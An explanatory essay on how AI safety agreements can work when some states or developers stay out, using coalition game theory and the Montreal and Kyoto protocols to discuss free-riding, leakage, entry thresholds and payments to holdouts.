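# Going ahead without holdouts: partial coalitions in AI safety agreements

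## Why a missing party matters

In an AI safety agreement, states, and sometimes companies, accept limits on how they develop or use artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No world government can order a sovereign state to accept such limits, so each state decides whether to join, and an agreement lasts only while its members prefer staying to leaving. The argument for seeking agreements anyway is that much of the danger crosses borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, describes coalitions as often better placed to deal with AI risks than single companies or countries.

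A coalition need not include everyone, and often cannot. A partial coalition is a group that puts an agreement into effect while some country, state or company whose conduct matters to the agreement's purpose stays out. The members' restraint may lower the total danger, or it may mostly shift dangerous work to those outside. It may also strengthen or weaken a norm, a shared expectation about proper conduct, which can influence governments that never signed the agreement. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for about forty years, mostly in cartels, pollution and trade, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

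### Terms

A *holdout* is a country, state or company that stays outside an agreement although its conduct matters to the agreement's purpose. If a group of governments caps the computing power a developer may use to train a single model, a country that hosts a leading AI developer and refuses the cap is a holdout, but a country with no AI industry or data centres is merely absent. *Free-riding* means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a developer that benefits from its rivals' spending on safety while keeping its own money.

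A free-rider may go on as before. *Leakage* is worse because the coalition's own restraint increases the restricted activity outside the coalition. If engineers and customers leave the capped developers for an uncapped one abroad, and it uses their talent and money to train larger models, the extra training is leakage. Training that the holdout would have done anyway doesn't count, since it was already a danger before the agreement. *Regulatory arbitrage* means moving or restructuring an activity so that it falls under laxer rules, as when a developer based in a member country rents a data centre in a non-member country for its largest training run.

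Many treaties bind nobody until enough parties have joined. The *entry-into-force threshold* is the number or weight of members required. For example, the cap might take effect once ten states with four-fifths of the world's advanced AI chips have ratified it. *Accession* is joining an agreement after the founders have concluded it. A government might watch the cap operate for three years and then accede.

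How much a holdout matters depends on who it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty on AI that would surpass people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Its drafters think such an agreement is viable only if both the United States and China join.

### Ten identical countries

The theory of why parties stay out began with cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical firms, some of which agree to restrict output to keep the price up. Outsiders sell at the same high price without cutting their output. The higher price leads them to produce more than before, so the model includes leakage. An outsider therefore always earns more than a member. The economist George Stigler had noticed the difficulty in 1950, writing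 that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

A cartel of this kind can hold together when firms are few, because a departure pushes the price down and the firm that leaves can lose more from the lower price than it gains from acting independently. The paper calls a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A *stable coalition* meets both conditions. With a finite number of identical firms, at least one stable size always exists, though it may be tiny. In the example that d'Aspremont and colleagues worked out, the stable size is three firms, whether the industry has four firms or 400.

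Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the idea to treaties and found that agreements without an outside enforcer add little when many countries share the resource. The logic is easiest to see in a linear game that Okada (2022) uses to introduce the problem in *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions*. In a version with ten identical countries, a country that restrains itself lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by *b*. If *m* countries restrain themselves, each gets *m* × *b* − 1 and each outsider gets *m* × *b*. While *b* is below 1, no country restrains itself alone. A coalition of *m* countries decides as one body, and restraint benefits its members only when *m* × *b* exceeds 1.

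| Countries restraining themselves | Member, *b* = 0.3 | Outsider, *b* = 0.3 | Member, *b* = 0.6 | Outsider, *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | none left | 5.0 | none left |

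If *b* = 0.3, three countries would lose by restraining themselves, so a coalition of three does nothing. Four countries would gain 0.2 each. If one of them leaves, the other three give up and every country's payoff falls to zero, so the leaver loses its 0.2. A fifth country would not join, because its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. A coalition of four is therefore stable, while a member of a coalition of five would gain by leaving because the remaining four would carry on.

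If the benefit doubles to 0.6, two countries are enough to make restraint worthwhile for both. Two is also the stable size, by the same reasoning as before, because a member of a group of three gets 0.8 and could get 1.2 by leaving. The coalition is smaller even though full cooperation is now worth far more. With *b* = 0.3, the coalition of four yields 8 across all ten countries, out of a possible 20. With *b* = 0.6, the coalition of two yields 10 out of a possible 50. When the benefit is larger, fewer countries are needed to make restraint worthwhile, and the rest can leave it to them. All ten would join only if *b* were between 0.1 and about 0.11, where even ten countries acting together barely gain from restraint.

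In *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trace the name for this pattern, "the paradox of cooperation", to Barrett. This pattern does not depend on the linear arithmetic, since Harstad (2024) reports in *On International Cooperation* that at most three countries take part under the quadratic functions common in climate economics. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still gives free-riding as the reason.

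The number of parties also matters, and AI may differ from climate in this respect. If there were only two countries and *b* were 0.6, the stable coalition of two would include everyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a race between two states or blocs. If either side defects, the race restarts, so neither can benefit from the other's restraint for long. A larger cut in the probability of catastrophe then makes the agreement more stable, the reverse of what happens with ten parties. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so whether it is closer to the two-party or the ten-party case depends on how many parties could do serious damage on their own.

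The usual stability test also has a weakness, because it assumes that a country quitting the group of five expects the other four to continue. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, object that the test treats governments as myopic, with each looking at its immediate gain and ignoring how others will react. In their model of the economy and the climate, farsighted countries sustain much larger coalitions, and several coalitions can coexist.

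The table shows how much foresight can change the outcome. At *b* = 0.3, each member of a coalition of eight gets 1.4. If one left, the remaining seven would get 1.1 each, and each could hope to get 1.2 outside a coalition of four. Members would keep leaving until four remained, and the first to leave would end up with 1.2, less than it started with. A government that foresees this stays, and the coalition of eight secures 16 of the possible 20. At *b* = 0.6, all ten stay for the same reason, since a departure would lead to a coalition of eight and leave the first to go with 4.8 instead of 5.0. That difference of 0.2 is a small margin for a treaty to depend on, and it disappears if governments misjudge one another.

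Okada's own answer is that every country eventually joins if negotiations are repeated and members can pay outsiders to come in. The proof requires that no country ever leave a coalition it has entered, which is a strong assumption about governments.

An entry-into-force threshold is meant to get the same result in one step. If it is set at ten, no country can free-ride, because a single refusal stops the agreement and costs the refuser 2.0. But countries may not believe the threshold will hold. Once one country has refused, the other nine would each gain 1.7 by lowering the threshold and going ahead, and the refuser, who can work this out too, would gain 2.7. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, points to the opposite danger: if too many states hold back in the hope that others will ratify, the treaty never takes effect and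 all of them regret it.

### Total effort and the weakest link

In the ten-country game, a unit of restraint is worth the same whoever supplies it. Greenhouse gas emissions work this way because they mix in the atmosphere. Protection against an epidemic may not, because a pathogen that one country fails to contain can reach all the others. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) separates the two cases formally. The protection everyone receives is the sum of all parties' contributions for a total-effort good, but equals the smallest contribution for a weakest-link good. If two villages on an island build their stretches of dyke three metres high and a third builds its stretch one metre high, the island is protected only up to one metre.

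A holdout can do far more damage to a weakest-link good, because it cancels everyone else's work. But it also has less to gain from shirking, because a party that builds a low dyke gets its own fields flooded. Caparrós and Finus find that identical parties don't need a coalition. When parties differ, whoever wants the least protection, or finds it most expensive, sets the level for all, and cooperation fails unless money changes hands. Well-chosen payments can make a coalition of everyone stable. Help is therefore often the remedy for a weak link, while a penalty is more likely for a free-rider.

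AI Impacts (2016) lists other kinds of global public good, including the "single best effort", which one capable country can provide for everyone, such as deflecting an asteroid. AI safety partly fits each kind. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) discuss the general idea in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, but it helps to consider each risk separately when analyzing holdouts.

Misuse is the risk closest to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon will look for the sufficiently capable model with the poorest safeguards, and precautions at ten developers won't stop that person from using an eleventh developer's model. But if the eleventh developer is a year behind the frontier, its models will provide that help a year later than frontier models could have, and defenders can use that year to prepare.

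Preventing accidents is more like a total-effort problem, where the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. When an AI system fails in a hospital or a power grid, most of the harm occurs where the system was installed, so each operator that takes more care reduces the total harm. A coalition keeps the benefit of its members' care even if outsiders do nothing.

Loss of control, where an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it, is harder to classify. One failure might harm everyone, as one escaped pathogen might. But each developer adds to the probability that at least one will fail, so care by any developer lowers the risk. Research on control is closer to a single best effort, because a laboratory that found a reliable method could share it with all the others, including holdouts.

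### Three developers

In an invented example, developers A, B and C each have a 10% chance per year of causing a global disaster, independently of one another. The chance of a year without disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the combined risk is 27.1%. A and B agree on precautions that cut their risks to 1% each, but C declines. The chance of a year without disaster rises to 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.882, and the combined risk falls to 11.8%. A and B were right to go ahead if C's conduct stays the same.

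C's conduct may change. Customers may move to C, or C may hurry because it sees a chance to take the lead. The agreement's gain disappears when 0.99 × 0.99 × (1 − *r*) = 0.729, where *r* is C's new risk. That happens at about 25.6%, roughly two and a half times C's original risk. C would then have added 15.6 percentage points of risk, fewer than the 18 that A and B removed. Beyond that point, the agreement has made the world less safe even though both members have kept every promise. The agreement may also make C safer. If A and B's precautions become the norm and C halves its risk to 5% without signing, the combined risk drops to 6.9%.

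Even with no leakage, A and B soon reach a point where they can do little more alone to reduce the risk. Nearly all the remaining risk is C's, and if A and B cut their own to zero, the total would still be 10%. At constant rates, the chance of at least one disaster within five years is 79% with no agreement, 47% with A and B's agreement, and 14% if all three run at 1%. The partial coalition is a large improvement but still leaves close to even odds of disaster, so much of its value lies in giving someone time to bring C in.

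These figures assume independence, so they somewhat overstate how much one developer's precautions reduce the combined risk. Developers who train similar systems by similar methods may share the same blind spots.

### A small demanding agreement or a wide weak one

Suppose C would join, but only if the limit were 5% for everyone. Three developers at 5% make a combined risk of 14.3%, which is worse than the 11.8% if A and B go ahead without C. On these figures, the stricter agreement between A and B is safer, but only narrowly. If C's risk outside the agreement rose from 10% to just over 12.5%, the weaker agreement with all three would be safer.

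Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the best-known argument for starting small in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and they saw this as a rational strategy. Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states, numbered from state 1, which wants the most restraint, to state 11, which wants the least. Members vote on one rule for all. If all eleven join at the outset, they settle on the rule that the middle state, state 6, prefers. If states 1 to 5 found the organisation alone, they settle on the rule that state 3 prefers, which is much stricter. The founders then admit the others in sequence, each once it is willing to accept the strict rule, so that growth does not weaken the standard.

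*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises the concern that the world trade system, where members decide by consensus, could lose some of its ability to promote cooperation as its membership grows, even if its founders faced no trade-off between size and cooperation.

Gilligan makes two objections. First, a strict rule for five states leaves the other six unrestrained, so greater depth among members may not produce a better overall result. Second, the argument assumes a single rule, but treaties often set different levels for different members, and he finds no trade-off when they can. In his numerical example, four states would each pollute 1 unit if left alone and a fifth would pollute 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four reduces the total to about 3.5, and a treaty among all five reduces it to about 2.2, with the dirtiest state cutting by only a third while most of the others cut by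 almost nine-tenths. Different limits would also help in the case of the three developers. If A and B stay at 1% and C signs at 5%, the combined risk is 6.9%, lower than under either agreement with a uniform limit.

His result has a limitation, which he states openly. The fifth state is better off outside the treaty and joins only because the model allows no treaty unless every invited state accepts, which rules out holdouts by assumption. The result is still useful to negotiators, who should check whether every member really needs the same rule before they leave anyone out to keep the treaty strict. For some AI limits a single rule may be necessary, since a ban on building superintelligence would not be a ban if it allowed one member to build a little of it.

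Other economists defend wide agreements even when they must be weak. The first steps of restraint often require little sacrifice, so a modest treaty can attract many members and achieve more than a severe one that few will sign. Harstad reviews this argument under the phrase "modesty may pay". *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2021) finds that broad, shallow and short-lived agreements can leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones, partly because members can tighten the terms of a short agreement at the next round.

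Some kinds of cooperation hardly raise the dilemma. Two governments that have agreed how to warn each other of an AI incident benefit whatever a third one does. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that partial arrangements matter even without wider participation, because they reduce uncertainty among the willing about how the others will respond. This argument is much weaker for limits on development, where the third government's conduct determines how much safety the first two get.

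Starting small and admitting members in sequence also takes time, and delay does more harm in some fields than in others. A trade organisation that waits ten years for a reluctant country loses ten years of commerce with it, but can make up some of the loss later. The founders of an agreement against loss of control of AI could not make up for a disaster that a holdout caused while they waited. They therefore have a stronger reason than trade negotiators to relax the terms early or pay a holdout to join.

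## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits and a fund that brought outsiders in

The 1987 Montreal Protocol commits governments to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, stayed out at first. Both later joined, and the treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. The Dutch government's treaty database lists no withdrawals.

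### The start

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required ratification by at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption, before it could take effect. Eleven small countries therefore could not have brought it into force without the big consumers. Developing countries were not essential, because rich countries consumed 88% of all CFCs. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

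The protocol's first limits were modest. Members had to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per head a year could delay each step by ten years, as long as it stayed below that figure. For China, with 1.1 billion people, the ceiling came to 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of world production in the early 1970s.

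The worry about China and India was mostly that their CFC use would grow. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, counts twelve CFC factories in China and four in India by 1989. He cites projections that rising consumption in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 baseline even if all four followed the treaty's rules. Little of this would have been leakage, since Chinese families wanted refrigerators whether or not Europeans gave up CFCs.

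Article 4 dealt with leakage through an early example of *non-party measures*, meaning trade limits, export controls or other burdens that members impose on outsiders under an agreement. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, each member had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-parties too. A company that moved its CFC plant to a non-member country could no longer sell the output back to members. Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and stop offering new subsidies for those exports.

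The treaty restrained exports of the chemicals partly through how it calculated a country's consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. A member that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 therefore counted 80 against its limit. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so a member that sold the 20 tonnes to a non-party had to count all 100. Developing-country members could not export to non-parties at all from that date.

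A country could escape the import bans without joining the protocol if it submitted its data and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the limits.

### The London bargain

When members met in London in June 1990, the protocol's 60 parties produced and consumed over 90% of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). About a hundred UN members had not yet joined.

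China had proposed a global fund the year before. It wanted industrial countries to pay the full cost and provide substitutes free of charge. India asked for $1 billion, according to the Indian newspaper The Hindu, and wanted the treaty to make technology transfer mandatory. Western companies held most of the alternatives, and Indian officials feared giving up chemicals that Indian factories could make for ones India would have to import.

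The result was the Multilateral Fund, which began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, the fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching, such as converting a factory, buying a patent or retraining workers. If members could not reach consensus on the fund, a decision needed a majority of both donors and recipients, so neither group could impose its terms on the other. India got less than it wanted on technology. Members had a duty to take every practicable step to transfer technology on fair terms.

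India's delegate told the meeting that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, but that the new text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend it to their governments. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. A British minister told Parliament that members raised the fund to $200 million when China announced its decision (Hansard, 1991).

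The London meeting also replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The treaty therefore became much stricter while gaining members, which proponents of small, demanding agreements consider difficult. It helped that developing countries had a later schedule and outside funding for their conversion.

France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had fallen behind on their payments to the fund by late 1992, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Members that agree to pay a holdout can still free-ride on one another's contributions.

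### Why outsiders joined

Some scholars think the treaty succeeded because the largest consumer, the United States, would have gained from acting alone. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that unilateral cuts were worthwhile for the country. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if nobody else made them, mainly by preventing skin cancers. That is a return of about $65 per dollar, whereas a country that showed restraint in the previous section's ten-country game gained less from it than it gave up.

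Sandler and Murdoch support this account with data on many countries in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*. They find that the cuts of the late 1980s fit a model in which each government pursues only its own interest, and that differences in income and in taste for environmental protection explain most of the variation. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable guide and thinks governments may also act for other reasons.

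Self-interest explains why the founders joined better than it explains why the holdouts stayed out. Before China's accession, a spokesman for its environment agency said that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but would keep making the chemicals because the pressure to modernise was too strong. Self-interest also helps explain why the United States was willing to pay. The US environment agency estimated the country's benefit at $3,575 billion if other countries made the cuts too, about $2,200 billion more than if it acted alone. The US share of the fund's first $160 million was $40 million.

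Cheap substitutes made it easier for everyone to agree. DuPont, a leading CFC producer, first called alternatives costly and unrealistic, then developed them fairly quickly. Pfluger argues that once they existed, the change took place inside industry, and consumers neither saw nor cared which coolant their refrigerator used. Governments also had an easier task because only a few companies had to convert. But the concentration of the industry in so few companies alarmed India, so substitutes alone would probably not have persuaded it to join.

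The remaining explanations are the trade ban and the payments, whose effects are hard to separate because outsiders faced both at once. For China, the evidence favours the payments. The ban on importing CFCs from outsiders applied from 1990 at the latest, yet China moved to join only when the fund was on offer. China's refrigerator makers exported, so they had reason to fear a ban on products. Its small foam companies sold mainly at home, where foreign trade measures could not affect them, and Pfluger finds that the fund's money gave them the motive to convert. India had less to gain from joining and exported few of the affected goods. Pfluger concludes that it joined both for the aid and to avoid sanctions.

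Accession dates suggest that the trade measures mattered to other countries. Excluding successor states such as Slovenia, the Dutch database shows nine countries joining in 1991, 21 in 1992, 31 in 1993 and 14 in 1994. The peak coincides with the tightening of the rules on trade with non-parties, but also with the fund's first years of operation, so the dates alone can't show whether the trade measures caused it. Later evidence also points to trade. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* finds that countries more exposed to regional trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments faster.

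Pfluger, following Barrett, thinks payments work best when backed by the threat of sanctions. The Montreal record fits that view, although it contains no example of a large developing country deciding whether to join in response to the threat alone.

### Illegal CFC-11

Membership did not guarantee compliance. Every member had to end ordinary CFC production by 2010, and countries reported that they had, but scientists kept measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had slowed by about half after 2012. Because CFC-11 breaks down at a known, slow rate, they could calculate that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the two hemispheres suggested that the source was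 in the north.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island and models of the winds that carried the air there. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mostly around Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Too few stations covered other regions to locate the rest. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

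Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes from the year before, and those from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level. The norm against making CFCs survived, since China's government treated the production as a crime rather than claiming a right to it. But the cheating had lasted for years, and its discovery depended on instruments that happened to be downwind.

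That weakness persists. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members discussed a gap between declared and observed emissions of another gas, HFC-23. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

### The Kigali Amendment

Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In October 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to cut HFCs. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019. Rich countries began their cuts that year. Most developing countries have so far only had to keep their production and consumption at or below a baseline, starting in 2024, and will make cuts later. A last group, which includes India and several hot countries around the Persian Gulf, faces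 its first limit in 2028. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified by mid-November 2026. The United States, China and India have all ratified. Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Monaco are among the 22 that have not, and the first three are more like holdouts than Monaco because they need air conditioning.

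The amendment has its own ban on trade with non-parties, which does not take effect until 2033. Nearly nine-tenths of the parties joined at least six years before the ban could have affected them. Some may have joined because they anticipated it, and developing countries could also expect help from the Multilateral Fund. Members did not need to impose the ban immediately to attract most countries, though these countries already belonged to a treaty that worked.

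Paying for the transition remains contentious. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reports. Members agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI also depends on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a handful of manufacturers produce the chips. A partial coalition that included these companies' home countries could deny a holdout the machines and chips, and several draft AI treaties take this approach. It would work less well for finished models, which are harder to stop at a border than drums of CFCs because anyone who has a model's files can copy them across.

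A grace period would also be riskier in an AI agreement. Ozone damage builds up over decades, so members could let China use CFCs for ten more years and still expect the ozone layer to recover. Ten years of unrestricted frontier AI development might be enough for a holdout to build the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

AI also has no equivalent of the new coolant. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, whereas a government that forgoes a more capable AI model gives up whatever that model might have done for its economy or its army. The fund could pay a Chinese factory to make nearly the same product in another way. An AI coalition could offer a holdout access to its members' approved models, but the holdout would then depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, the kind of dependence India feared in 1990.

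## The Kyoto and Paris agreements without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, was the first treaty to put binding limits on greenhouse gases. The limits applied only to industrialised countries, whose combined emissions were to fall 5.2% below the 1990 level by 2012. China and India were parties but had no limits. The treaty also had no equivalent of the ozone agreement's ban on trade with outsiders.

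The United States, then the largest emitter, signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, because the treaty exempted developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest. According to *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), the US government objected that the treaty did not include "meaningful" participation by all developing countries and would put American companies at an unfair disadvantage. The Senate had voted 95–0 in July 1997 against any treaty that limited US emissions without new commitments from developing countries.

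### How Russia gained a veto

The UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* sets out two conditions for the treaty to enter into force. At least 55 parties had to ratify it, and they had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%, so neither could block the treaty alone. After President George W. Bush withdrew US support in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries could reach 64% with Russia but only 47% without it, so the treaty could not enter into force without either Russia or the United States.

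Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, notes that the number of ratifications passed 55 early. But the ratifying countries' share of emissions remained too low until Russia ratified in November 2004 and raised it to 61.6%. The treaty took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

Russia got a lot in return for ratifying Kyoto. Its target already allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990, and its industry had shrunk so much since the end of the Soviet Union that it expected to have a large surplus of emission permits to sell. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this would help the case for ratifying Kyoto. The US refusal to ratify had also removed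 the most likely large buyer of Russia's surplus permits, which gave Russia another reason to seek other concessions.

The European Union, Japan and Canada had already declared that they would treat their targets as binding even if Russia stayed out. The threshold therefore did little to delay them, but it gave Russia a veto over whether the treaty took legal effect. The founders of an AI agreement could create the same problem if they defined the threshold by share of advanced chips. Before setting it, they would need to work out which country could block the agreement if the one most likely to refuse did so.

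### Canada's exit and a shrinking share

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. IISD's *Putin signs on the dotted line* reported that the government repeated the promise in late 2004 without giving a timeline. By 2011 Canada's emissions were well above the 1990 level. That December its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and the exit took effect a year later. He put the cost of staying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars and argued that a treaty that did not cover the United States and China could not work. The holdouts gave Canada a public justification for leaving, but the cost was a reason to leave regardless of what they did.

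Kyoto's members agreed to a second round of limits for 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take new targets. The countries that did take them produced only around 15% of world emissions. The second round needed 144 acceptances to enter into force, and it did so on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

The norm that only rich countries accept binding limits did not last. The share of global emissions under Kyoto's limits fell mostly because emissions grew in countries without limits, and much of that growth would have happened without Kyoto. To measure leakage, economists had to find out whether the limits themselves had moved emissions abroad.

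### Counting the carbon in imports

Governments report the emissions from their own territory, so a country can meet its target by closing a steelworks and buying the steel elsewhere. For example, a country might emit 100 million tonnes a year and trade no carbon-intensive goods. If it closes a steelworks that emits 10 million tonnes and imports the same steel from a foreign plant that emits 14 million, its domestic emissions fall to 90 million. But its *carbon footprint*, which is domestic emissions plus the carbon embodied in imports minus the carbon embodied in exports, rises to 104 million. The *leakage rate* is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. Here it is 140%, so the closure raises global emissions.

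Real footprints are harder to calculate because a car may contain parts from a dozen countries. Researchers use tables of what each industry buys from every other industry to trace the steel, electricity and other inputs back to where they were made.

*Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) uses data from 1995 to 2007 on 40 countries that accounted for over 80% of world emissions. It compares the four years before most countries ratified Kyoto with the four years after. Emissions per head grew by about 4% in countries that had accepted limits and by 20% in the others.

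The gap might only mean that governments expecting low emissions were more willing to accept limits. To address this, Aichele and Felbermayr looked for factors that predicted ratification but did not themselves affect emissions. They used past population growth and membership of the International Criminal Court, reasoning that governments that favour multilateral treaties tended to join both the Court and Kyoto. By this method, they estimated that Kyoto's limits reduced domestic emissions by about 7%, left carbon footprints unchanged, and raised the ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

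This result is less certain than it sounds. Without eight formerly communist countries in the sample, the domestic cut disappeared and footprints rose by about 12%, although the smaller sample makes this estimate less reliable. China also joined the World Trade Organization just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports boomed. That boom could account for the result if countries with limits turned to Chinese goods more than other countries did, for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Leaving China out of the comparison barely changed the pattern, but *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* reports in a note that the other countries' footprints were not recalculated, so the export boom remained in the data.

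Their second study, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), looked at trade between pairs of countries in 12 industries. A recession or an election in Germany affects its imports from everywhere, so Aichele and Felbermayr could remove such influences by comparing Germany's imports from countries with limits to its imports from countries without them. They found that a country's limits raised the carbon in its imports from countries without limits by about 8%. Those imports also became about 3% more carbon-intensive. The carbon in imports rose by about 20% for basic metals but fell for textiles.

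Using a different statistical method, they estimated the overall increase at 2%, which they treat as a lower bound. The 8% figure measures growth in one flow of imports, and they caution that they cannot convert it into a leakage rate without knowing how much the limits cut emissions at home.

### Why other estimates are lower

Most later studies find less leakage. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* (Hartl, 2019) repeated the analysis of Kyoto with other data and controls and put leakage at slightly above 4% of traded emissions. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2017) examined the European Union's carbon market, where companies must hold a permit for each tonne they emit, and found no evidence that it had caused leakage in manufacturing.

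Other estimates fall in between. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, which covers cement and steel in 140 countries, estimates that leakage cancelled about 13% of the domestic emissions cuts. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, calculated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries. The median was about 3%, but the average was 14% because a few industries, such as metals, and some small open economies had much higher rates.

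The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Aichele and Felbermayr recorded only whether a country had ratified limits, so their estimate may include the effects of other changes made at the same time. Studies of carbon markets measure how a particular cost affects companies, and for years that cost was low. European governments gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free. The OECD's *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024) names this as one likely reason for the moderate effect, and adds that differences in carbon prices between countries may still be too small to move much trade. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) also notes the limited variation in prices, and calls the results of the 2015 study controversial.

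Low leakage under these conditions is weak evidence that leakage would be low under a stricter agreement. If a coalition exempts the activities most likely to move, few of them will move, but the coalition will also get less restraint. An AI agreement that stopped the largest training runs would place a far heavier burden on developers than European steelmakers bore when they received free permits.

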